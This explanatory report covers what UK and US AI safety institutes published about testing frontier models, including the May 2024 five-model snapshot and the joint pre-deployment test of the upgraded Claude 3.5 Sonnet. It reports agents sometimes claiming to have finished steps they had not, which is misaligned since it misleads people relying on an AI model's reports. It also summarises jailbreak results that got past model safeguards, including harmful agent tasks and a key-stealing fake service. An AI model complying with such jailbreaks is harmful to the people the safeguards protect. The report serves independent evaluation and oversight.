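# What Government AI Safety Institutes Have Published About Frontier Models

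## What the institutes are and how they test models

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks they may pose. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Both have since tested frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They often tested these models before public release, and they have published some of their findings.

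The British institute, UK AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team about four months old that ministers made permanent on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The American institute, US AISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement-science agency, and followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In 2025, UK AISI became the AI Security Institute and US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since changed its name again, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in 2026.

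### No power to license

Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. The British founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argued that a state body was needed because nobody outside the AI companies could verify the companies' own tests, and only governments could run tests that draw on national-security secrets. But it also said the new body was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) repeated these limits and described the institute's work as a secondary check on the developers.

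The American position is similar. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to draw up a voluntary framework, under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly created no licensing, preclearance or permit requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised the framework in August 2026 but that the White House had not released it by 10 September. On 10 November 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would make reviews mandatory, with developers giving their models to the National Security Agency rather than to CAISI.

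### Access by agreement

No law requires developers to hand over unreleased models, so access has depended on their promises. UK AISI was launched at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It later reported that leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed there to collaborate with governments on safety evaluations. By early 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before release.

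On 1 April 2024, ministers from the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding for their institutes to work together, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). The institutes planned a common approach to testing, at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, and staff exchanges. Both countries also agreed to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. An early use of the agreement came within months, when UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared its results with the American institute. ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model* reports this based on the account of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and gave UK AISI access.

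US AISI gained its own access on 29 August 2024, when it announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive major new models from each company before and after release, and work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

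In 2024, shortly before the second global summit in Seoul, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the British approach was failing to provide proper assurance of safety, and called for statutory powers in place of voluntary access. The concern is reasonable, because a company that dislikes a test can decline the next one. However, voluntary access did produce tests of unreleased models within months, which no statute had done.

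### The tests

Institutes have limited time to test a model before its release. For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first ran trial versions of their tests on a "development set", a separate batch of practice tasks, and checked the results for anything that held the model back. They then adjusted prompts and software, ran the full tests, and shared initial findings with Anthropic before the release. Their methods fall into a few types that recur in nearly everything the institutes have published. Most are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when pushed rather than what it usually does.

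Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. Testers ask the model hundreds of questions and grade the answers, often with the help of another model. LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as troubleshooting a protocol or interpreting a DNA sequence. The weakness of this format is that a model may find the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones. The questions may also have been in a model's training data, so the institutes develop private tests alongside public ones.

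Capture-the-flag challenges come from computer-security competitions. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a target system, and the model has to break in and find it. Scoring is simple because testers only need to check whether the model produced the string. UK AISI used 47 such challenges in the Claude test, 15 public and 32 private, and had experts rate each by the skill it demands. The levels, from lowest to highest, are "technical non-expert," "cybersecurity apprentice" (one to three years of professional experience), "practitioner" (three to ten years), expert, and state-backed team. None of the challenges reached the last level.

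Solving a challenge of this kind takes many steps, so the model must work as an agent. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, such as a command line or a Python interpreter. The model replies with an action, which the software carries out inside a sealed virtual machine before sending back the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or uses up its budget, which was 100 messages in the American cyber tests. Agent tasks also cover software engineering and AI research. Some allow partial credit. In MLAgentBench, the agent has to improve a machine-learning model, and US AISI scored the results on a scale where the starting point was 0% and the best human result was 100%. Much of this testing runs on Inspect, a framework that UK AISI released as open-source software in April 2024.

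Automated runs show whether a model fails, but not how close it came to succeeding. Experts probe the model to find out. In the Claude test, UK AISI's specialists returned to challenges the model had failed and looked for the least help it needed to succeed. They might describe the vulnerability in the prompt and see whether the model could exploit it, or correct the model's course when it got stuck during a run. This is closer to real misuse, in which a person and a model would probably work together.

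Safeguard tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop a model from helping with such requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around them. UK AISI put harmful requests to Claude with and without jailbreaks, had another model judge whether each answer complied, and then checked samples of those judgments by hand. It also ran the main jailbreak on harmless science questions to see whether it made the model less capable. If it did, the jailbreak would be less of a threat than its compliance rate suggests.

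Uplift studies provide the evidence closest to actual harm, but are the rarest kind. They measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, for instance with only an internet search. UK AISI listed them among its four methods in February 2024, but neither of that year's two joint reports includes one. The American biology testers thought that watching people do laboratory work would indicate real-world impact better than multiple-choice questions.

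### What the scores mean

A score is hard to interpret on its own, so the institutes compare it with the scores of reference models, which are already released models that testers run on the same tasks. If a reference model does as well as the new one, the release probably adds little to what anyone can already do. The comparison is imprecise because prompts and tools that suit one model may hamper another. In the 2024 Claude test, the institutes deliberately tuned their prompts and tools for Claude so that they would not understate any lead over the older models.

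A human baseline is the score that people, usually specialists, get on the same tasks. Baselines vary in quality. The LAB-Bench baseline comes from PhD-level biologists, who could skip questions, unlike the models in the main test. To adjust for this, US AISI gave the biologists the expected score of a random guess on each question they skipped. For the cyber challenges, the only baseline was the record of competition teams, whose fastest solutions took from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The testers called this a rough proxy for typical human performance.

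Scores also depend on elicitation, the prompting, tooling and budgeting that draw out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied in late 2024 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe rewriting prompts, adding ways to recover from errors and rerunning the full tests. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost. More time or money might have raised the scores, and users with months to experiment will find tricks that testers missed, so it seems safest to read any such score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

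The number of attempts counts too. Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of N attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35, so it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

A task that a model solves about one time in ten adds a tenth of a point on average at Pass@1, but more often than not adds a full point at Pass@10. Pass@10 makes sense where an attacker can easily check the result and try again, as with a password that either works or doesn't, but less sense where a failed attempt would raise an alarm.

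The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the chance of success stays the same, and it applies to one task at a time. It is badly wrong for an average across tasks. On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, the upgraded Claude succeeded in 26.5% of single attempts. If every challenge had that chance of success, Claude would have solved about 95% of them within ten attempts. The actual Pass@10 was 32.5%, because Claude solved some challenges on nearly every attempt and never solved 27 of the 40. The choice of N can also change a ranking. No reference model beat Claude on single attempts, but the best reference model at Pass@10 scored 35%.

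That reversal amounts to one challenge out of 40. The testers report a standard error, which estimates how far a score might have moved if they had happened to pick other tasks of the same sort. They calculate it by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. Claude scored 26.5% with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, and the nearest reference model scored 25.8% with a standard error of 6.5, so the gap is too small to show that either model is better. Smaller task sets give even less certain results. With 14 tasks, a single success moves the score by 7 points. The testers of o1 warned that the standard error leaves out how much the results would change with a differently designed agent, and that may well be the larger uncertainty.

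### What gets published

The institutes publish only some of this work. UK AISI aims to publish a selection of its results, leaves out proprietary, sensitive and security-related material, and keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. In the Claude exercise, it withheld all its biology findings. The institutes' publications include statements of method, reports on single models and surveys of the whole field, such as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Some exercises are mainly trials of the evaluation process. According to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the public model Llama 3.1 405B through standard benchmarks to learn how to run evaluations jointly rather than to produce new results.

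| Kind of document | Issued by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of purpose and method | DSIT, UK AISI | November 2023, February 2024 |
| Snapshot of unnamed models | UK AISI | May 2024 |
| Joint pre-deployment reports | US AISI and UK AISI | November 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), December 2024 (o1) |
| Joint pilot on a public model | US, UK and Singapore institutes | Tests run October–November 2024 |
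| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with UK AISI as secretariat | First full edition January 2025 |
| Comparisons with Chinese models | CAISI | From 2025 |
| Trend report | UK AISI | December 2025 |
| Tests of named models on simulated cyber-attacks | UK AISI | 2026 |

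## The May 2024 test of five unnamed models

UK AISI published its first full set of test results on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The blog post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, covers five large language models that major developers had already released to the public. UK AISI did not identify the models, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It ran the tests in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

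The UK government said in a press release, reprinted in SystemTek's *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024), that no other government-backed organisation had yet published evaluation results. UK AISI had released a few findings in February, also on unnamed models, including that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The May publication added detail about tasks, attempts and grading, but gave no results from the pre-release testing that UK AISI had already begun.

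### Chemistry and biology questions

The science test used more than 600 private questions written by experts, in four areas. Basic biology covered textbook material. Advanced biology and advanced chemistry required knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory experience. Automating biology covered lab robots and laboratories that run experiments remotely for customers. Some questions were phrased as a novice might ask them, often with misconceptions that a good answer had to correct, and others were phrased as if by a specialist in a hurry. The models wrote out their answers instead of choosing from a list.

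For comparison, people with PhDs or relevant work experience answered the same kinds of question, and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each one. Most models did about as well as these experts, but Green was slightly weaker and Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often. Purple did better than the experts on questions that asked for research ideas in advanced biology. Models did worse on code for lab robots, where they sometimes used made-up functions.

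The comparison has two weak points. The first is the small number of experts: two people answered each basic biology question, three answered each question in chemistry and in automation, and eleven shared out the advanced biology questions. The other is the grading. UK AISI used a language model to grade the answers and checked it against human graders. It almost never accepted an answer that people had marked wrong (less than 1% of the time), but it often disagreed with them about which answers were partly right. UK AISI measured this with Cohen's kappa, which counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

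κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.52 between the automated grader and people, and 0.8 between the people themselves. If graders would agree on 40% of answers by chance, for example, those kappas would mean about 71% agreement between the grader and people, and 88% between people. The grader's lower agreement with people matters most for Yellow, because its gap from the experts consisted largely of partly complete answers, which the grader handled worst.

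The test also measured only whether models could supply knowledge. UK AISI wrote that it wanted to test scientific planning and execution next, and that it was running uplift studies, but the May results include none of those studies.

### Security challenges

UK AISI gave the models 105 capture-the-flag challenges: 83 public ones for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students and 10 private ones written by its own experts. The models could run code, use a command line and edit files. For the harder challenges, they also had specialist security software like the tools human competitors use.

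The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university set, models sometimes worked out what a compiled program did, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography was the hardest area. Models got credit for a challenge if they succeeded once in three attempts, so the scores somewhat overstate their reliability, and the university-level failures are stronger evidence of their limits.

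Models did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, which UK AISI took as a sign that the models had not simply memorised public solutions. This inference is reasonable, but each of the ten private challenges was worth 10 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a large difference. UK AISI also cautioned that challenges written for teaching may not test the skills that matter most in real attacks.

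### Agent tasks

The agent tests measured whether models could do digital work, mostly software engineering, without human help. Short tasks, such as fixing a problem on a Linux machine, would take an expert less than an hour, while long tasks, such as building a web application, could take four to 20 hours. Most tasks came from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. UK AISI added one short and one long task of its own. Models attempted the short tasks ten times, with a limit of 300,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt, and the long tasks five times, with a limit of 10 million.

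Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks, and Green completed less than 10%. No model finished a long task, though some reached early milestones. On short tasks, the models often made small errors, such as faulty code syntax. On long tasks, they made good plans but failed to test their work or correct early mistakes, and sometimes reported finishing steps they had not finished. UK AISI first listed Green among the models that attempted the long tasks, but later wrote that it had not assessed Green on them.

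Poor software around the models could have caused these failures, so UK AISI tested its agent software on the GAIA benchmark. It scored 25%, against 32% for the best system at the time and 24% for the one ranked just below. A badly built agent is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a better agent would probably have raised the scores somewhat.

UK AISI summarised the result as "no current models were able to tackle long-horizon tasks". This overstates the finding, since at most three models attempted the long tasks.

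### Safeguards

UK AISI reported safeguard results for four of the five models (Red, Purple, Blue and Green). Testers used harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and a private set of requests for information people are unlikely to need for any harmless purpose.

UK AISI first asked the questions without jailbreaks. Most models complied with relatively few, but Green complied with up to 28% of the private set. UK AISI then used jailbreaks it had developed for each model, which it described as relatively basic. With these, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. UK AISI tuned each jailbreak on one batch of questions and measured it on another, so the jailbreaks were not fitted to the test questions.

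UK AISI showed the compliance rates under attack in a chart without stating the exact figures, and journalists reported different ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* gave 90–100% over five attempts, while Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* gave 98–100%. Both ranges support the conclusion that the safeguards gave little protection against even a modest effort. The tests did not establish how harmful the answers were, because the harmful questions had no answer key. However, the jailbreaks did not substantially reduce accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, which is indirect evidence that the harmful answers may have been accurate too.

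### What the missing names cost

UK AISI used the same colour for each model throughout, so readers could put together a partial profile of each one.

| Model | Science questions, against experts | Short agent tasks completed | Long agent tasks completed | Harmful questions, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Similar overall, better on research ideas | 20–40% | None | Complied with almost all |
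| Blue | Similar | 20–40% | None | Complied with almost all |
| Green | Slightly weaker | Under 10% | Accounts conflict | Complied with almost all |
| Red | Similar | No result | No result | Complied with almost all |
| Yellow | More partial answers | No result | No result | No result |

Green completed the fewest short tasks of the three models with agent results, and it was also the most likely to answer harmful questions without a jailbreak. Its developer knew which product Green was, because UK AISI shared detailed findings with each company about its own model. The developer's customers did not know, though a company choosing a chatbot for its staff would want to.

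Names alone would not have shown which versions were tested, because developers often change a model without renaming it. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that outsiders did not know whether UK AISI had tested the latest versions. It also quoted Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, who guessed that the five did not include OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. Her guess about GPT-4o fits the dates, since OpenAI released it in May, after the tests.

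Anonymity also made the results hard to check. Outsiders could have run the public tests, including HarmBench and the student security challenges, on the likeliest candidates using the public Inspect software. But if their scores had differed from the published ones, they could not have known whether the cause was the wrong model, a newer version, different prompts or a mistake by UK AISI. Outsiders could not rerun the private questions or the jailbreaks. Independent review might have made up for some of this, but UK AISI was still setting up an outside panel to review its future publications.

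Readers also could not follow a model over time. If Green's developer fixed the model's safeguards that summer, readers could not see the improvement in any published score. The same problem affects UK AISI's later trend reporting, which pools or anonymises many results.

### Why UK AISI withheld the names

The post does not explain why it refers to the models by colour. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that UK AISI declined to identify the models or the companies. Its leaders have only repeated the general policy of withholding sensitive material, as director Ilott and chief technology officer Leung did in *Our First Year* in November 2024. UK AISI had evaluated 16 models by then. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that UK AISI cited security and intellectual property as reasons.

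These are good reasons to withhold jailbreaks and private questions, but weaker reasons to withhold the name of a product that anyone could use. One security argument for withholding the name is that identifying the model that is easiest to jailbreak would tell people which one to misuse. In 2026 the New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name a system that UK AISI's testers had prompted into giving harmful answers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). However, UK AISI did not withhold names consistently. Six months after the May post, it and US AISI named Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they published its jailbreak results.

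UK AISI may also have left the models unnamed to protect its relations with developers. It could test public models without special access, but it needed the companies' goodwill to see new ones early. That goodwill was uncertain in May 2024, when the Ada Lovelace Institute had just cited Politico's reporting that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the early access they had promised. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, later told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. He was not talking about the unnamed models, so the link is a guess, but this motive and security together explain the missing names better than security alone.

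### How the press read the results

Several outlets led with the jailbreaks, and some mistakenly applied the finding to all five models. Cybersecurity Dive, for example, reported that the safeguards of all five were ineffective. The mistake was easy to make because UK AISI wrote that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable without adding that it had reported safeguard results for only four.

Because the models were unnamed, journalists wrote about the best-known companies. *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* (Villegas, 2024) set the results beside safety statements from OpenAI, Meta and Google, although the government had confirmed only that the models were in public use. NBC Boston's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco* reported that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to give the government access. Readers could easily conclude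 that UK AISI had tested those companies' models, and it may well have. But withholding the names put every major developer under the same suspicion without giving any of them a specific result to answer for.

Infosecurity Magazine also concluded that language models were probably not much help to cyber-attackers. The tests do not support this, because they measured models working alone rather than helping a person. UK AISI's February paper had found a limited number of tasks on which models might make a novice attacker faster or more capable.

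### What the results can still answer

Some of the May results are useful without the models' names, as long as the reader knows how many models were tested. In April 2024, at least some public models could answer specialist science questions about as well as a small group of experts, and two could finish some software tasks lasting under an hour. Weak safeguards were not limited to one company, since all four models with results were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

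The failures are less certain, since the scores are lower bounds and UK AISI may not have included the strongest model available. Tech.eu noted that the results did not cover bias or misinformation, even though UK AISI's February paper had described a test of biased career advice.

The scores describe models that companies had released by April 2024, and UK AISI has since moved from student security puzzles to simulated cyber-attacks. The scores are still useful as a baseline for that date. For example, no model completed a software task that would take an expert four hours or more. Later tests can show whether newer models complete such tasks, but not how much Purple's successors have improved, because the test did not name the model behind that label.

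## The joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. On 19 November they published a technical report and a short summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They named the model, whereas UK AISI's snapshot six months earlier had covered five unnamed models. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel pre-release tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also briefly mentions the testing.

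### How the institutes set up the test

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests, compared methods and helped each other interpret the findings. The tests covered four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The reference models were the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. Neither institute included o1-preview in its software tests, so "the best reference model" in those results means the better of the earlier Sonnet and GPT-4o.

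Most of the tests ran the model as an agent, and the software sent it a record of all its earlier steps at every turn. Some tools were specific to the domain, such as a program for taking apart compiled code in the cyber tests. After trial runs on practice tasks, staff still found and corrected a few bugs in the real test tasks.

The institutes tuned these agents mainly for the two Claude versions, so comparisons with OpenAI's models favour Claude, while the comparison between the two Claude versions should be reasonably fair. A tie with o1-preview is therefore more informative than a narrow win over it would be. Every model got the same number of attempts and messages, regardless of what it cost to run.

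### Biology

US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a total of 1,166 questions, and compared the models with the benchmark's baseline of PhD-level biologists.

| Question set | Questions | What the questions ask for | Upgraded Claude against the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and changing DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting tables from research papers | Similar |
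| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting figures from research papers | Significantly weaker |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Finding and fixing problems in laboratory protocols | Significantly weaker |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning multi-step work to combine pieces of DNA | Significantly weaker |

US AISI considered the sequence, protocol and cloning questions the most relevant to biological risk because they resemble steps in laboratory work with dangerous organisms. Claude scored higher than the experts on one of those three sets and well below them on the other two.

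Because the experts had used software for the sequence and cloning questions, US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter with packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that start a copying reaction. It then repeated the test without these tools. The tools significantly improved the scores of both the upgraded Claude and o1-preview on sequence questions, but had no clear effect on cloning. Without them, the upgraded Claude scored below the experts on every set except TableQA.

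So Claude's one win over the experts depended on its ability to write and run code. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) described the sequence questions as formulaic tasks that often benefit from specialised software. But anyone who wanted help with DNA sequences could give a model the same free packages, and US AISI argued that results with tools are the better guide to real use.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was more pessimistic, writing in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety." The biology evidence does not support a claim that strong. Claude's lead was slight and confined to one question set, and US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI may have tested it, but it withheld its biology findings, so readers cannot tell whether they were reassuring.

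US AISI also ran all eight question sets without tools and let the models decline to answer, as the experts could. The models skipped more questions than the experts did and were still wrong more often on the questions they answered. Part of that gap is because the experts had software and databases that the models lacked.

Multiple-choice scores may also exaggerate practical skill. For the successor benchmark, Laurent and colleagues required models to write their own answers and often to find the relevant paper or file first. The accuracy of current models fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task. The human experts also chose from a list, which may have raised their scores too, so it is hard to say which way the format biased the 2024 comparison.

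### Public security challenges

US AISI's cyber test used Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 challenges from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The challenges cover six categories, including cryptography, web security and forensics. Each has a "first solve time", the time that passed in the competition before any team solved it. This is a rough measure of difficulty, because teams may have worked on other challenges first, and one competition counted only its top eight teams.

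The upgraded Claude solved 10 of the 12 challenges that human teams had first solved within 20 minutes, but only three of the 28 that took longer. The hardest challenge it solved had taken the first team 75 minutes, and Claude solved it in two of ten attempts.

With ten attempts allowed, the upgraded Claude solved 13 challenges (32.5%), and the best reference models, the June Claude and o1-preview, solved 14 (35%). Each reference model solved the same 13 plus one more, which it solved in only one of its ten attempts, so its lead depended on a single lucky run. In December, when US AISI and UK AISI retested both Claude versions for comparison with o1, the upgraded model scored 35% and the June model 32.5%.

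The choice of agent appears to have made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues had tested both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own agent, and neither solved any challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes unless the testers broke it into guided steps. In US AISI's test, the same models solved challenges with first solve times of 20, 32, 52 and 75 minutes. This may be partly because US AISI's agent kept a record of every step, while the earlier agent kept only the last three, and because US AISI fixed bugs in some challenges.

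A higher message limit would probably not have raised scores much. US AISI and UK AISI report that cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered Claude's single-attempt success rate by less than one percentage point. A limit of 15 reduced every model's score significantly.

### UK AISI's difficulty levels

UK AISI rated its 47 challenges on its skill scale, which runs from level 1 (technical non-expert) and level 2 (apprentice) up to levels 5 and 6 (state teams). Each task's creators proposed ratings, and a UK AISI researcher then adjusted them for consistency.

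A task can have several ratings because UK AISI rated it separately in each skill it requires. For example, UK AISI rated a challenge that asks the model to break out of a restricted part of a computer's file system at level 2 for exploiting vulnerabilities and for handling operating systems, but at level 1 for network operations. UK AISI warned that a rating does not mean the task resembles what people at that level do in their work.

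| UK AISI cyber tasks | Number of tasks | Upgraded Claude | June Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-expert level | 29 | 26 (90%) | about 24 (82%) |
| All apprentice level | 14 | 5 (36%) | 4 (29%) |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities, non-expert level | 17 | 14 (82%) | 10 (59%) |
| Network operations, non-expert level | 18 | 13 (72%) | 11 (61%) |

The June Claude was the best reference model at both levels. GPT-4o solved 52% of the non-expert tasks and none of the apprentice tasks. The upgraded Claude solved one more apprentice task than the June version. Its largest lead was in exploiting vulnerabilities at non-expert level, where it solved 14 tasks against 10. The standard errors there are about 9 and 12 percentage points, so even this 23-point gap could be partly chance.

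The December rerun suggests that such scores are unstable. The upgraded Claude scored 46% at apprentice level, ten points higher than a month earlier, but on 13 tasks instead of 14. One more success and one fewer task are enough to explain the rise.

No model solved any of the three tasks at practitioner level or above. The upgraded Claude also failed all eight tasks that required apprentice-level skill or higher in planning and carrying out an attack, although UK AISI said its tests did not cover this area thoroughly. Claude did slightly worse on private tasks than on public ones. Memorisation could explain the gap, but the two groups of tasks also differed in content, and UK AISI had not graded their difficulty blind.

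### Where the model got stuck

UK AISI's specialists then probed three of the tasks that Claude had failed. In each case, Claude understood more than it could do.

One apprentice-level task involved redirecting traffic on a network. Claude found all the devices and, once it understood the task, made a correct plan, but it could not carry out the plan even when a specialist guided it. In another apprentice-level task, on a website's login system, Claude sometimes identified the right weakness but could not write a working exploit, even after specialists gave it the correct strategy and part of the code. The hardest of the three tasks required combining three vulnerabilities. Claude consistently found two of them, but hints did not help it with the third, which involved cryptography.

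A person would already need real skill to finish these attacks with Claude's help, and this requirement is more informative about misuse than the failed scores alone. But three tasks are a small sample, and the specialists had little time to try different kinds of help.

### Software and AI development

US AISI used MLAgentBench, a set of 13 machine-learning tasks by Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *MLAgentBench*. In a typical task, the agent gets a working but mediocre program, such as one that identifies sea animals in underwater photographs, and has to improve it. Huang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the result was at least 10% better than the starting point. US AISI replaced this with a continuous score:

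score = (agent's result − baseline result) / (best human result − baseline result)

If the starting program labels 50% of photographs correctly and the best human entry labels 90%, an agent that labels 70% correctly scores 50%. US AISI scored anything below the starting program's result as 0% and anything above the best human result as 100%. Where no public leaderboard existed, it used the highest possible result in place of the best human one, so 100% does not always represent a result a person has achieved.

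The upgraded Claude averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best reference model. The 48% figure is uncertain, because the report's detailed results list 46% for the June Claude. Either way, US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the June Claude. GPT-4o averaged about 23%.

The models' relative scores varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. The upgraded Claude had the highest score on six of the nine tasks. It scored 80% on predicting the progress of Parkinson's disease, compared with 43% for the June model, but only 10% on making a language model run faster, compared with 47% for the June model.

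US AISI made the tasks easier in some ways by dropping four that had little or no starter code, writing much fuller instructions and letting agents check that their submissions had the right format. These changes helped the models spend their 60 messages on machine learning, but working out what to do is also part of an engineer's job. *FML-bench* (2025), a later benchmark for research agents, makes a similar criticism of the original tasks, noting that most of them are single-file programs, unlike real projects.

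UK AISI used a collection of tasks it had assembled, just over half of which came from METR. It grouped them into families of variants of a single task. The upgraded Claude succeeded on 66% of software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the June model. On general reasoning tasks, such as finding information in documents, it succeeded on 47%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o, the best reference model in this category.

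Both leads depend heavily on UK AISI's decision to give every family equal weight in the averages, so that a family with 20 runs counts as much as one with 1,000. The upgraded Claude's advantage in general reasoning comes largely from one family of 30 runs, which asked models to work out whether activities were profitable. Claude succeeded on 87% of these runs and GPT-4o on 37%. Without that family, the averages are about 39% and 35%.

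One task family distorts the software result in the opposite direction. Models had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming service that would steal users' access keys. The upgraded Claude succeeded in 20% of attempts and the June model in 50%. Without this family, the upgraded Claude's lead grows from about 2 points to 9. UK AISI also reported that it had not run some tasks the planned number of times, and that it may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

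The upgraded Claude averaged 5% on UK AISI's machine-learning tasks, and neither reference model completed any of them. UK AISI's staff read Claude's attempts to remove near-duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. Claude tried a wider range of solutions than the other models, but it did not test its programs on a small part of the data or check why they were slow.

### Safeguards

The safeguard tests produced the largest effects in the report. Both institutes found that jailbreaks got past the safeguards built into the upgraded Claude. UK AISI measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, while US AISI rated how helpful its answers were.

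UK AISI had developed its main jailbreak against the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tested the jailbreak on HarmBench and on 46 private requests for help with crime, fraud or self-harm, from a collection it had written in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The June model had complied with almost everything on the first attempt. The upgraded model complied with 78% of the HarmBench requests and 72% of the private ones on the first attempt, and with 98% and 85% within five attempts.

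The lower first-attempt figures do not show that Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, because, as UK AISI pointed out, a jailbreak fitted to one model often works less well on another. Two other public jailbreaks gave conflicting results. One got 61% compliance from the upgraded model within five attempts, compared with 36% from the June model, while the other got 19% from the upgraded model within 20 attempts, compared with 53% from the June model.

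UK AISI also tested the model on harmful agent tasks, which require using several tools to do something malicious, with AgentHarm, a test it had built with the security company Gray Swan AI. A simple jailbreak raised the compliance rate from 13% to 84%, and the score for how well the model carried out the tasks from 6% to 71%. The tools were simulated, which made the tasks easier than real crimes. When it complied, the upgraded model did no better than the June model. It often failed to open web pages, or made excuses for tool errors when it could have tried another approach.

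US AISI used four jailbreaks, one of which was UK AISI's main one, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. An automated grader scored each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (an expert answer). Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

That grader was a version of the upgraded Claude itself, with its tendency to refuse removed. US AISI adjusted the grader to match staff scores on 50 sample answers. The final version gave the same score as staff on 32 of the 50 and was within one point on 47. It scored higher than staff in 14 of the 18 disagreements, so the published scores may be slightly too high. Agreement on new answers is likely to be lower, since US AISI used the same 50 answers to improve the grader and to check it.

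As in the May 2024 test, the harmful questions had no answer key, so a high-scoring answer could still give wrong advice. But UK AISI's main jailbreak lowered Claude's accuracy on difficult, harmless science questions only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

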